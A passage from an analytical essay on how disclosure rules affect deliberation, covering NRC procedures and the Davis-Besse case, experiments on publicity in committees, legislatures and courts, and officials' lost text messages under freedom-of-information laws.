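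The rule has an advantage over a series of one-to-one talks, because all five members can hear an objection at the same time. But the distinction it draws is hard to enforce. Suppose the commissioners are discussing how reactors age, which seems permissible. One mentions a plant that has applied to run for another twenty years, and another says she would want better data before agreeing. She may be thinking aloud or may have just formed a reasonably firm position, and only the people present can judge which.

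An outsider also has to know about a discussion before challenging it. The August 2026 procedures still include a form for recording these private discussions and a caution to participants. A record that a discussion took place helps an investigator, but it gives much less information than the summary the Bank of England publishes of its private stage. The voting records begin two years before the NRC started using the rule, so a researcher could check whether members' written comments became shorter or their votes more uniform afterwards. With so short a period before the change, only a large difference would be meaningful.

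### What the record missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse found a large cavity beside the nozzle. Leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the reactor's high-pressure cooling water.

The NRC had known for months that Davis-Besse might have cracked nozzles. In August 2001 it asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a planned shutdown at the end of March 2002. The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant down sooner, then dropped it and accepted a compromise date of 16 February.

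The NRC's inspector general, who has considerable independence within the agency, investigated this decision and reported in December 2002. He concluded that the staff had been heavily influenced by a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the agency seemed to demand absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, when the law required reasonable assurance of safety. The chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the first conclusion and defended the staff's technical judgement. The second finding comes close to defining mission drift in a safety regulator, because it means the burden of proof had moved from the company to the agency without anyone changing the rule.

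The public record did not expose the problem in time. Outsiders could follow the request for inspections and see that Davis-Besse had obtained a later date, but they could not see the arguments over the draft order. The staff did not complete a full written justification until about a year after the decision, when the damage was already widely known. The commissioners' voting records could not have helped, because the staff made the decision without a commission vote.

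GAO reviewed the case in 2004 and found that the NRC should have discovered or prevented the corrosion, but that its inspections and its assessments of FirstEnergy gave it an inaccurate picture of the plant. FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had knowingly given the agency false information. Publishing more of the NRC's deliberations would not have corrected the agency's errors about the plant.

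A requirement to publish the draft order and the reasons for dropping it might still have exposed the change in the burden of proof. The staff would have had to defend the delay before the cavity came to light. But they might also have responded by not drafting such orders until they were certain to issue them. The inspector general avoided that problem because he could question staff and read internal papers afterwards, but by then the plant had run for months with a badly damaged vessel.

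### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The NRC still publishes commissioners' votes by name. *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2025 Commission Papers* has a separate entry for Commissioner Christopher Hanson's vote on how long inspectors should stay at one plant, dated 12 June, the day before the White House dismissed him. But other changes have made the voting record a poorer guide to how the agency reaches its decisions.

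The most important change is White House review. An order that President Trump signed in February 2025 requires independent agencies to send significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews regulations for the president. According to *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026), the NRC now publishes draft rules only after it and OIRA agree on them, and the president decides if they cannot. Steve Burns, a former NRC chairman, told Camacho that this had made the agency's process less transparent. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that supports advanced reactors, calculates that a review takes 70 days on average. The public then usually gets about 30 days to comment.

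Commissioners did not choose this form of displacement. A commissioner's vote sheet can explain her view of a draft, but no equivalent record covers the exchange with OIRA that may change the draft. Knowing that the White House must approve the text, commissioners may also vote for what they expect it to accept. Three current officials told Camacho anonymously that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the Energy Department or the White House, and sometimes at their direction. Two Energy Department officials said that the administration's representative at the NRC had not told commissioners how to vote on specific items. *Independence does not mean isolation* (Acharya, 2026) reports that Ho Nieh, the current chairman, defended the agency's autonomy in June and argued that rising demand for power requires faster licensing.

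A second order, from May 2025, gave the NRC eighteen months to rewrite its regulations. The commissioners changed their voting procedures to meet the deadline. The table compares the usual rules with those for the rewrite, as set out in the NRC's *Alternate Rulemaking Procedures for Finalizing Executive Order 14300 Rulemakings* (2026).

| Step | Usual procedure | Final rules in the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
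| First extension of a member's voting time | 5 days | 2 days |
| Extra time for late voters once a majority has voted | 3 business days | 2 business days |
| Comments from other Commission-level offices | 5 business days | 2 business days |
| Response to a draft decision that adds a colleague's separate views | 3 business days | No special allowance |
| Public notice of the affirmation session | 7 days unless a majority agrees to less | Secretary seeks shorter notice if needed to meet target dates |
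| Release of votes and papers | Under the NRC's own guidance | Also has to be consistent with White House review |

The basic voting period is the usual 10 business days for eleven of the seventeen rules and 15 for the other six. But commissioners will find it harder to get more time, and they have less time to answer a colleague's dissent. They also waived seven of the usual format requirements for staff papers because they had already worked closely on the rules. That may be efficient for them, but outsiders, who did not take part in that work, have to rely on the papers alone.

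The commissioners had planned a public meeting on the rewrite as a whole. In a letter to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, Nieh (2026) explained that they chose staff-led meetings on each rule instead, because these would allow more thorough discussion and fit the comment periods better. The public can question staff about technical details at these meetings but does not hear the commissioners explain how the changes fit together.

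Whether the rewrite amounts to mission drift is open to dispute. One proposal, published in July 2026, would remove the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". Readers can compare the NRC's reasons with decades of its earlier statements, as advocates of openness hope. But the president ordered the rewrite publicly, and in 2024 Congress told the NRC to give more weight to efficiency and the benefits of nuclear power. The published record helps people argue about a change of direction but gives them no power to stop one that the government openly wants.

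Changes to inspections have followed the older, more open route. The NRC's *Recently Released Commission Documents for 2026* (2026) lists the staff's paper on routine reactor inspections under 18 February, and the commissioners' voting record followed on 26 March. Between those dates, Nilsen reported from an internal document that the agency proposed to cut annual inspection hours by 40%. Critics could therefore read about the proposal and object before the decision. They might have had less to read if the change had been a significant rule that needed OIRA's approval first.

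An independent source of technical criticism is also shrinking. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, has reviewed reactor safety since the 1950s. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), a rule published in November 2026 would end the committee's reviews of licence renewals unless the commissioners ask for one. It would also end the committee's right to propose new rules and receive an answer within 90 days. The committee's chairman supported the change, and the NRC says it will focus the experts on the most important safety questions. However, age-related damage like that found at Davis-Besse develops in old plants with familiar designs.

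In September 2026 two senior Democrats on the congressional appropriations committees, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked the NRC for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about the rewrite, with management's replies. They also asked for the commissioners' vote sheets and the advisory committee's letters (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The staff filings are probably the most valuable of these records, because commissioners' votes can show a 3–2 split over a rule, but at both Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse the important warnings, or the decision to set them aside, came from lower in the organisation.

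## Experiments in which publicity was assigned or varied by law

At most of the bodies described so far, something else changed along with the disclosure rule, such as how soon the Federal Reserve announced its decisions or how many seats the Surface Transportation Board had. Researchers therefore can't tell how much of any later change in members' behavior came from publicity.

Researchers can measure the effect of publicity better if they assign it at random, or if a law opens some bodies to the public and leaves similar ones closed. They have used these methods to study student committees, Vietnamese delegates, American state legislators and Brazilian judges, but never a regulator.

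### Committees in a Zurich laboratory

In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2016) put 132 students into groups of three for twenty rounds of a guessing game. In each round, two students formed a committee, and the third was an observer who judged how well informed they were.

A coin toss picked one of two jars. The blue jar held 11 blue balls and 9 red ones, and the red jar held the reverse. The committee had to say which jar it was. Each member had a 25% chance of being well informed, which meant receiving a ball that matched the jar's color. Otherwise the member got a random ball from the jar, which matched its color 55% of the time. Members knew whether they were well informed, but the observer did not. The committee chose red only if both members voted for it, so blue was the status quo.

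Members first reported the colour of their ball to each other, then chatted for 90 seconds, then voted. They could lie or stay silent about their ball and about whether they were well informed. Under the first rule, the observer saw only the committee's decision. Under the second, she also saw each member's vote, and under the third, she could also read the whole discussion. Under all three rules, she learned the jar's colour before estimating how likely the members were to be well informed. A member earned two points for each percentage point of the observer's estimate and nothing for a correct decision.

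Suppose the jar is red. Anna is well informed and has a red ball, while Ben is poorly informed and has a blue one. If the observer sees only the decision, she has to give them the same score, so neither gains by misleading the other. Anna says she is well informed, Ben defers to her, and both vote red. In theory, such committees are wrong 25.3% of the time, and only when both members are poorly informed. After a correct decision, the observer should therefore put each member's chance of being well informed at 0.25/0.747, or 33.5%, which gives each of them 67 points.

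If the observer can read everything, Ben scores zero by admitting that he is poorly informed. In the model every poorly informed member has the same reason to lie, so Ben can't rely on Anna's claim to be well informed either. He does know that another member's ball is right 66% of the time on average (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.55), compared with 55% for his own, so he should put the chance that the jar is blue at only 38%. But a well-informed member never needs to change his mind, so if Ben announces blue and then votes red, the observer will conclude that he is poorly informed and give him zero. If he sticks to blue, he has a 38% chance of being right and scoring 37.7%, which gives him an average score of 14.5%. He therefore votes blue, and the committee gets the answer wrong although one of its members knew it.

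The table gives the share of wrong decisions.

| What the observer saw | Jar was blue | Jar was red | Overall | Overall, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% | 25.3% |
| Decision and votes | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% | 25.3% |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% | 33.8% |

Committees were right 73% of the time in secret and 67% of the time in full view. The loss is smaller than the paper's title suggests, and it is about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

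The evidence is much stronger that publicity changed which mistakes committees made. Members who stuck to their first opinions rarely agreed on red, so they wrongly kept the status quo more often and wrongly abandoned it less often. On these figures, full publicity is preferable if a wrong change is more than about twice as harmful as a wrong failure to change. Publicity may therefore suit a safety regulator whose members must agree before they license something, but not one whose members must agree before they shut something down. In Levy's model, where members can't talk to each other, secrecy favours the status quo instead, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on whether members deliberate.

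The students were also more honest in public than the model predicts. The model predicts that committees like Anna and Ben's always fail when the jar is red and the discussion is public, but only 45% did. Many poorly informed members switched to the right answer, partly because observers punished switching less than they should have. About half of the public claims to be well informed were true, compared with the quarter that would have been true if the claims were uninformative.

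Fehrler and Hughes had expected committees under the middle rule, with private discussion and public votes, to do as well as secret ones. Instead, these committees made almost the same mistakes as fully public ones. Well-informed members lied about their ball 19% of the time and kept quiet about it another 5%. The observer scored each member on his own vote, so a well-informed member lost nothing by misleading a colleague. If enough of them did so, correct votes would become rarer and more impressive.

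The Bank of England combines a private discussion with named votes, on the theory that privacy protects candour. This experiment suggests that privacy may not be enough if outsiders rank members against each other. But unlike most regulators, the students had no reason to care whether their committee was right. They were also given their information and could not improve it by working harder. The design therefore leaves out the discipline effect, so it can measure the harm publicity does but not its possible benefits.

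### Delegates in Vietnam's National Assembly

In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) randomised publicity among people whose careers were at stake. Vietnam is a single-party state, but its National Assembly questions ministers in public twice a year, and delegates sometimes embarrass them. The researchers excluded members of the Politburo, the party's top leadership, from the assembly's 493 delegates and drew 144 of the rest at random. They made sure these 144 resembled the others in who had nominated them, whether they served full time, whether they were past retirement age and how often they had spoken before.

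In early 2010 VietnamNet, the country's leading online newspaper, gave each of the 144 delegates a page. When the next session began, it posted their speeches and questions every day with a scorecard. The scorecard showed how many of a delegate's questions criticised the government, and compared the delegate with the most active, average and least active delegates. The newspaper also told each delegate about the page in a hand-delivered letter.

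The other delegates' words were also public, but in files of 200 pages or more on the assembly's website. The researchers and several assistants had needed over a month to tally them. The experiment therefore changed how easily outsiders could find a delegate's remarks without changing the law on publication. A regulator that makes its old transcripts searchable by name may affect its members similarly without releasing anything new.

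On average, the pages had no detectable effect. Between the previous session and this one, the number of questions per delegate changed by 0.02 more among the 144 than among the others, and the share of critical questions by 0.9 percentage points more. The margin of error for the number of questions runs from a fall of about 0.27 to a rise of about 0.30, and the average delegate asked only 0.37 questions in the session, so the experiment could easily have missed a large average effect in either direction.

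Malesky and colleagues then looked at provinces where more people could read the pages. Their full model puts the effect of a page on the number of questions at

0.27 − 0.18 × I

where I is the number of internet subscriptions per 100 residents. In an average province, with about 1.3 subscriptions, the effect is close to zero. In Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, with about 8, a delegate with a page asked roughly one question fewer, and the critical share of questions fell by about 12 percentage points. When the researchers compared the session with the average of the five earlier ones, the same calculation gives a fall of about 0.4 questions and five percentage points.

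The pages had the opposite effect on debates about bills, in which delegates discuss the wording of a law and seldom confront a minister. Delegates with a page spoke more in the provinces with the most internet use, by about 0.6 speeches in the two big cities. They seem to have worked harder where it was safe and kept quiet where it was not, showing both the discipline and conformity effects. An overall count of contributions would have hidden this difference. But the researchers had no full record of earlier debates, so they could not check whether these delegates already spoke more about bills before they had pages.

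Delegates with a page were also about 10 percentage points less likely to keep their seats in the 2011 election. The authorities were 9.5 points less likely to renominate them, although this estimate is less than twice its standard error. The authorities also influence how difficult a candidate's race is. Among the delegates who stood again, each question asked in the session made a delegate with a page 3 points more likely to end up in one of the hardest districts, while it slightly improved a delegate without a page's chance of an easy district. Leaders may therefore have valued criticism when few people noticed it but punished it when it was easy to find. Malesky and colleagues warn that this evidence is tentative, because the delegates who went on asking questions under scrutiny were not a random group.

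Their explanation depends on the authoritarian setting. In their account, the party lets delegates question ministers to learn about discontent and give influential people a limited say, without letting disputes spread. Voters mostly look on. The researchers found no sign that the pages changed turnout, spoiled ballots or confidence in the assembly, so a delegate who annoyed a minister could not count on voters for protection. They contrast this with a pilot study in Uganda, which has competitive elections. Members of parliament who received scorecards there became more active.

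Anderson (2013), in *Sunshine works*, a reply from the World Bank, interprets the same figures as favourable to openness. They imply a small positive effect in the provinces where more than 80% of delegates work, though this could be due to chance. Internet access by itself was also associated with more critical speech. Anderson adds that the delegates with pages differed from the others before the experiment began.

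The first of these points follows from the formula, which is positive below about 1.5 subscriptions per 100 residents. The second is weaker because people in well-connected provinces differ in many other ways, and the original finding is weaker for the same reason. The experiment randomized which delegates got a page but not which provinces had the internet, and few provinces had nearly as much of it as the two big cities. It is therefore stronger evidence that publicity can silence critics in some places than of why it does.

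Malesky and colleagues also say that delegates may have taken their complaints to informal talks with colleagues or senior officials. If so, ministers lost less criticism than the fall in public questions suggests. A later experiment in the assembly, recorded in the AEA RCT Registry, informed some delegates of citizens' views. In the 2018 session, these delegates prepared more for debate and were more willing to speak than those in the control group. Delegates in a single-party assembly can therefore respond to the public, and informing them of citizens' views may work better than exposing them to public scrutiny.

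### American state legislatures with and without open meetings

American state legislators face real elections, and many dislike open-meeting laws. They argue that nobody can strike a deal in public, because each side has to be seen defending its original position. Many legislatures have exempted themselves in recent decades for this reason.

Harden and Kirkland (2020), in *Does Transparency Inhibit Political Compromise?*, used differences in when states adopted such laws and exempted their legislatures from them. Suppose a legislature passes 40% of its bills before it becomes exempt and 44% afterwards. If legislatures whose rules did not change went from 38% to 42% over the same years, the exemption probably made no difference. The method assumes that passage rates in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and the researchers' supporting material includes tests of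 that assumption.

The researchers examined how much legislation passed, how polarised and partisan legislators were, how much policy changed and how late budgets were. If openness prevented compromise, open legislatures should have passed less, divided more sharply along party lines and finished their budgets later. The estimated effects were negligible and did not consistently point in one direction. Unlike the average result from Vietnam, these estimates were precise, so large effects are unlikely.

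Their result is strong evidence against the legislators' argument, at least as a claim about what legislatures produce. It is less informative about deliberation, because the outcomes would look the same whether members bargain just as well in public or party leaders strike the deals in their offices, whatever the law requires of committee meetings. Legislatures also choose when to exempt themselves. If they tend to do so when they expect more conflict, an exemption could help them and still appear to have no effect.

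The wider results suggest that openness did little good as well as little harm. In their later book, *The Illusion of Accountability*, Kirkland and Harden conclude that open meetings did not change how legislators behaved or help citizens to influence them. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Research shows government transparency benefits special interest groups, not citizenry*, policy followed public opinion equally closely whether meetings were open or closed, and citizens did not become better informed. But states with open legislatures had more organised interest groups, which can pay someone to sit through a committee meeting and report on it. Few citizens have time to do this themselves.

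For a regulator, this concern outweighs the reassuring finding on compromise. A meeting about technical standards may attract even fewer ordinary citizens than a legislative committee does, while the companies affected have a strong reason to attend. If members adapt to whoever is watching, openness could increase the influence of the industry they regulate.

### Televised judges in Brazil

Brazil's Supreme Court has broadcast its deliberations live since 2002. Most top courts hear arguments in public but deliberate in private.

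In *Television and Judicial Behavior*, Lopes studied cases from 1988 to 2015 in which the court ruled on whether a law was constitutional in general, apart from its effect on any particular person. Lopes used the same basic method as the work on state legislatures to estimate how much the justices' behaviour changed beyond what would otherwise be expected. After the broadcasts began, the justices wrote longer opinions and engaged with each other more often. Lopes concludes that, like politicians given free television time, they tried to maximise their own exposure.

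Both the justices and Federal Reserve officials spoke at greater length once they expected an outside audience, but the justices interacted more while the officials asked fewer questions. A live audience may reward a sharp exchange with a colleague, while someone reading a transcript five years later is more likely to notice a mistake. More interaction does not necessarily mean better deliberation, since a justice may interrupt a colleague for the benefit of viewers without either of them learning anything. Length is also ambiguous, because a long opinion may answer more objections or just give its author more time on screen.

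The study covers a single court that introduced television once. The court's membership and workload also changed between 1988 and 2015, so the result depends on how well the comparison estimates what would have happened without cameras. Other researchers counted pages and also found that decisions became longer, but they studied the same court and reform, so their finding adds less support than a result from another country would.

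The cameras may also have had little free discussion to damage. In *Deciding without deliberating*, da Silva (2013) blames the court's internal rules and practices for much of its poor deliberation. Justices read opinions written beforehand, so a colleague's argument may arrive too late to affect them. Pesquisa FAPESP reports that da Silva interviewed 17 current and former justices, whom he promised anonymity, and concluded that the rules harmed their deliberations. If he is right, turning off the cameras would not fix the problem. The NRC's commissioners also exchange written votes, and they do so without being televised.

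Counting dissents would not show much about the effect of television either, because on a small body one member's habits can easily outweigh the effect of a disclosure rule. *Dissenting Votes on the Brazilian Supreme Court* (Rosevear et al., 2024) attributes two-thirds of the court's dissenting votes to one justice, Marco Aurélio.

### Which results apply to an appointed regulator

The groups in these studies had different audiences and different job security, which may explain much of the difference in their behaviour. Brazilian justices serve until a compulsory retirement age, so they could speak more on television without risking their jobs. Vietnamese delegates depended on the authorities for renomination, and some of them went quiet. An appointed commissioner with a long, secure term has some of the justices' freedom. Commissioners whom the president can dismiss, as is now the case at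 most American commissions, have more in common with the delegates, although they work in a country with a free press and can usually find another job.

Job security is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Federal Reserve governors are well protected from dismissal and still seem to have disagreed less after 1993. No law protects a member's standing with economists, investors or future employers.

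The state legislatures are probably the weakest guide to how publicity affects a commission. They have far more members, and party leaders can negotiate for the rest, so a rule about formal meetings may hardly affect their real bargaining. Commissioners have to do more of their own bargaining, and the Sunshine Act restricts it directly. The finding that open meetings did not delay legislation therefore gives little reason to doubt the commissioners who said the Act made them talk to each other less.

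The laboratory experiment comes closest to a regulator's task, because members had different information about a question with a right answer. But the observer learned that answer at the end of every round, while people judging a regulator that guards against rare disasters may never learn it. If the observer never found out the jar's colour, she could judge Ben only by whether he disagreed with Anna and whether he changed his mind. Under the model's assumptions, sticking to blue would then be worth 18.9% to him instead of 14.5%, and switching would still be worth nothing, so he would have a stronger reason to defend a position he no longer believed.

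Both experiments were also too short to show how regulators adapt to publicity over time. The students played for about two hours, and the Vietnamese researchers measured behaviour in a single session of about a month, when the pages were new. Regulators have years to find out who reads the record, and they may relax if nobody does, or learn to keep their serious arguments out of it.

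## Freedom of information and the records officials did not keep

Freedom-of-information laws let anyone request documents that a public body holds. Some of these laws are decades old, so civil servants have had far longer to adapt to publicity than the subjects of any experiment. The laws rarely open meetings to outsiders, but they expose the memos, emails and messages in which officials advise each other. An official can avoid this exposure by not creating or not keeping the document.

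### Three kinds of chilling

Critics of freedom of information laws warn of a chilling effect, meaning that officials become less frank because outsiders may read their advice. The phrase covers three different reactions. An official who thinks a company's safety test is worthless may telephone her manager and write nothing, write that some questions remain about the method, or send her manager a blunt text message from a phone whose messages nobody archives.

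If an official who objects to a product calls her manager or sends a text that isn't archived, the manager still learns what she thinks, and only outsiders and later staff lose the information. This is displacement, and it mainly damages accountability. If she instead writes blandly and says no more than she writes, the manager may approve the product without knowing that she objected. This is the conformity effect, and it can damage the decision itself.

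### What researchers found in Britain

The UK's Freedom of Information Act took effect in 2005. Tony Blair, whose government had passed it, called himself a "nincompoop" in his 2010 memoir for doing so, and argued that governments cannot debate hard decisions without some confidentiality. A House of Commons committee heard similar evidence when it reviewed the Act in 2012. *The chilling effect of the Freedom of Information Act 2000*, a note by the law firm Kingsley Napley, reports that one witness said the original idea had been to release the facts behind decisions, not the confidential debate about them.

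The main study of the Act found much less harm than this. In *The impact of the Freedom of Information Act on central government*, Hazell, Worthy and Glover (2010) examined whether the Act had met its aims and what else it had changed. They interviewed officials, journalists and people who had requested documents, surveyed requesters, and studied stories in the national press. The BBC (2010) reported that they found "very little evidence" of a significant chilling effect. *Evaluating Freedom of Information*, from their research centre, the Constitution Unit at University College London, lists the chilling effect among several myths that the work challenged, along with the belief of the Act's supporters that it would increase trust in government.

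According to Kingsley Napley, the researchers thought the Act had not harmed the quality of advice, but that the written record might sometimes be less full and frank than the advice itself. Ministers could therefore be right that the files had become less informative, even if they were wrong that officials had stopped speaking their minds. The committee remained unsure how large the effect was and supported leaving the law as it stood.

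Officials also had less to fear from the Act than its critics implied. Public bodies can withhold policy advice if the public interest favours secrecy, and ministers can veto a release, as they did in 2009 with Cabinet minutes on the Iraq war. The study therefore measured how officials behaved under a law that often protects their deliberations, and it provides little evidence about a regulator that publishes everything.

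The original study also came too early to show what messaging apps would do. WhatsApp started in 2009, when most of the research was over. Worthy (2025) warns in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20* that private channels could undermine the Act's benefits. He was one of the original study's three researchers, so he is not someone who always expected the law to fail.

### Sweden's archives

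If disclosure gradually leads officials to keep fewer records, the damage should be easiest to see in Sweden, where the right of access dates from 1766. The right is part of the constitution, and *The principle of public access to official documents*, published by the Government Offices of Sweden, describes it as a way to guarantee an open society.

For *The impact of Sweden's access laws of archives*, Holly Perrin Yoos interviewed six Swedish archivists, asking whether the right of access affects how much records reveal about what government does. Three worked in the department of the National Archives that inspects and advises other agencies, and three worked at agencies elsewhere in government. Archivists are well placed to judge because they can compare an agency's recent files with decades of older ones. But six is a small number, and archivists see only what an agency has chosen to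 file.

Counting documents would not settle the question either. *Openness, Privacy and the Archive* traces how Swedish rules gradually required agencies to archive more kinds of documents and strengthened the presumption that they would keep them. The Swedish National Data Service's *Public access and secrecy* explains that such rules matter because a right of access would be meaningless without documents to examine. Under rules like these, an archive can double in size because it now includes routine correspondence, even though officials are writing down fewer of their doubts.

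Swedish law also gives officials some privacy, since it generally does not treat drafts and working notes as official documents unless the agency archives them. Officials can therefore work through ideas in writing without making them public, but they also have a reason to discard their notes afterwards. The Swedish evidence neither shows nor rules out that public access led officials to keep fewer records.

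### Finding a document that nobody wrote

A researcher who reads only the files cannot tell whether a short file reflects a simple decision or a cautious official. Interviews reveal more, because officials can say what they chose not to write down, but many omissions would still go unreported. If one official in ten had left something important out of the record, and half of those would admit it, a hundred interviews would produce five admissions. A researcher could fairly call that very little evidence of omissions, although the true figure would be twice as high and the missing documents might be the ones that mattered most.

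Other evidence can show that a record is missing. A final paper may refer to an objection that appears nowhere else in the file, or a correspondent may have kept a copy. Researchers could also compare subjects that the law protects from disclosure with those it exposes. Shorter notes on every subject may be due to new technology or heavier workloads, but if only the notes on exposed subjects get shorter, disclosure is the more likely cause. Neither the British study nor Yoos's interviews included this comparison.

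Inquiries and courts have a further advantage over researchers, because they can compel people to explain what is missing.

### Messages in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry

The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, used her legal powers in 2023 to demand Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages from his time as prime minister, along with his notebooks and diaries. The Cabinet Office went to court to avoid handing over material it considered irrelevant, but the High Court ruled for Hallett that July.

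About 5,000 messages from Johnson's old phone were still missing, covering roughly February to June 2020, when Britain entered its first lockdown. Johnson denied deleting them and suggested a technical fault. Rishi Sunak, finance minister at the time, said he had changed phones several times and no longer had his messages. The inquiry could still read many of the exchanges because other members of the group chats had kept their copies.

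The Scottish evidence points more clearly to fear of disclosure. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister during the pandemic, told the inquiry in January 2024 that she had deleted her messages, but that officials had recorded anything important elsewhere. The inquiry also saw a group chat from August 2020 in which Ken Thomson, a senior civil servant, reminded colleagues in a partly joking tone that their messages were "discoverable under FOI" and that they should know where to find the button for clearing the chat. The Scottish government later decided to stop using messaging apps for official business from 2025.

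### The Commission president's messages with Pfizer

In April 2021 *The New York Times* reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had spent a month exchanging texts and calls with Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive. The EU was then negotiating its largest vaccine contract. The journalist Alexander Fanta asked for the texts on 4 May 2021, according to the European Commission. A year later Matina Stevi, who had written the newspaper's story, asked for them too. The Commission told her it held no such documents.

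EU courts normally presume that an institution is telling the truth when it says it does not hold a document. According to the EU General Court's *Stevi and NYT v. European Commission* (2025), an applicant can overturn the presumption with relevant and consistent evidence that the document once existed. The institution must then plausibly explain why it cannot produce the document. Stevi had unusually good evidence because Bourla had told her in a recorded interview that he and von der Leyen texted when they had something to discuss. The EU's auditors had also reported that they received no information about the preliminary negotiations for the contract.

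The judges accepted this evidence and asked what had happened to the texts. The Commission could not say whether anyone had searched von der Leyen's phones or deleted the messages, or what had become of her old devices. On 14 May 2025 the court annulled the Commission's refusal. It held that EU institutions must, as far as possible, draw up and keep records of their activities, and that they cannot undermine the right of access by failing to register documents. It did not find that anyone had destroyed the messages to avoid disclosure.

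The Commission let the deadline for an appeal pass, so the judgment stands (Eccles, 2025). That July it sent the newspaper a fuller account. PBS's *EU chief's texts to a pharma boss during pandemic were likely erased* reports that von der Leyen's head of cabinet, Björn Seibert, looked at the messages in 2021, concluded that they only helped to arrange calls, and did not keep them. North Shore News' *EU chief's texts to a pharma boss during pandemic were likely erased* reports that von der Leyen had since changed phones several times and that her office said the old ones had been "formatted and recycled".

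This account is hard to reconcile with the Commission's position in court. At the hearing in November 2024, its lawyers said they did not know whether the messages had ever existed, but von der Leyen's closest aide had apparently read them three years earlier. Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, says he checked them in the summer of 2021, which would be after Fanta had asked for the texts.

Seibert may have been right that the texts were trivial. The Commission's rules require staff to register a document only if it contains important information that is not short-lived, or may require follow-up. But von der Leyen decided whether her own texts met this test, although they might expose her conduct, and nobody else can now check her judgement.

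The Jacques Delors Centre's *This is not a text message* (2026) attributes a motion of censure in the European Parliament to the judgment. Von der Leyen survived the vote. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had already criticised the handling of Fanta's request. Her office received another complaint in 2025, and Hickey (2025) told the complainant that the office had informed the Commission and pointed to its existing recommendations on recording text messages.

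By then the Commission had also lost a text that France's president had sent von der Leyen about a trade deal with the South American bloc Mercosur. A journalist asked for the text in January 2024, but von der Leyen's office left the request untouched for 15 months. The Commission eventually answered that her phone had deleted the message automatically. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to retain text messages sent by heads of state* (2026) calls this maladministration. The Ombudsman could not establish whether the message had disappeared before or after the journalist asked for it.

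The Commission has given two reasons for the automatic deletion. A spokesperson said it saved memory on the phone, according to heise online's *Signal Messenger*. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that its services had recommended the setting to prevent leaks. The second reason is also a fear of disclosure, though by hackers and leakers rather than through lawful requests, and the setting prevents both kinds of disclosure equally.

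In June 2026 the Ombudsman recommended that the European Commission preserve any document once someone has asked for it. She also wanted it to keep all texts between commissioners and national leaders or ministers for a reasonable period. Her recommendations are not binding. The European Commission (2026) replied in a letter dated 25 August.

### The regulator that lost its own chair's texts

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American financial markets. Between late 2021 and 2024 it fined more than a hundred firms over $2 billion in total because employees had discussed business on channels the firms did not archive. One round, in September 2022, came to more than $1.1 billion.

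Three weeks after that round, SEC staff backed up the phone of their own chair, Gary Gensler, and did not do so again for almost eleven months. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Special Review* (2025) describes what went wrong. On 6 July 2023 the phone stopped communicating with the agency's device management system, although Gensler still used it normally. In August the IT department began automatically wiping any phone that had been out of contact for 45 days, assuming it was lost or unused. Four internal reports listed Gensler's phone as inactive, but nobody followed up.

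The system wiped the phone on 6 September, which removed the SEC's own applications but left the texts in place. Staff then tried to fix the phone quickly with a factory reset, which destroyed the texts.

Gensler and his staff said that he usually texted about practical matters such as scheduling, much as Seibert said of von der Leyen's messages. Investigators could check this at the SEC because the agency recovered some of the texts from other people's phones, and they reviewed about 1,500 messages. About 56% of the conversations were logistical and 6% were personal, but 38% concerned the agency's substantive work. In one, Gensler and another commissioner discussed a proposed settlement with a large financial firm.

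The recovered messages are not a random sample, because most of the search covered 34 employees whom Gensler's staff thought he texted most often, and the original list left out his fellow commissioners. The missing messages could be more or less substantive than the ones investigators read. Even so, a claim that an official's texts are only about scheduling deserves less trust when nobody can check it.

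The SEC's IT department took four months to tell the inspector general that some of Gensler's texts had been lost. The agency did not notify the National Archives until June 2025, and the public report followed in September. The SEC had meanwhile closed requests for "any communications" without searching Gensler's texts, so those requesters never learned that messages were missing.

The SEC paid no fine. It removed the texting application from most of its phones in March 2024 and accepted the inspector general's five recommendations. By July 2025, the agency had reported possible losses from 21 devices.

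### Fear, convenience and poor systems

These cases prove that officials did important business in places where records did not survive. They are much weaker evidence that disclosure laws were the reason. The SEC lost Gensler's texts through incompetence, and people who wanted to hide them probably would not have waited for a faulty policy to wipe them. Von der Leyen and Bourla had an obvious practical reason to text during a pandemic. Not keeping their messages is more suspicious than sending them, but an aide who really thought them trivial would not have kept them either. Only the Scottish chat directly shows an official thinking about the law while discussing deletion.

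Officials' lost text messages did not necessarily replace memos. Twenty years ago, many of these exchanges would have been telephone calls, which nobody could have requested either. Messaging may even have increased the amount of private conversation that investigators can sometimes recover. Showing that texts replaced memos would require evidence that officials once wrote such things in the files and then stopped.

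The known cases also don't show how common the practice is. Suppose each participant in a chat has a 60% chance of losing or deleting it, independently of the others. A conversation between two people then disappears completely 36% of the time, while one among ten people disappears less than 1% of the time. Investigators will therefore recover a larger share of group chats than of private exchanges, where people are probably franker. A shared deletion timer makes the loss worse, because it deletes every copy at once.

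### Matching the remedy to the cause

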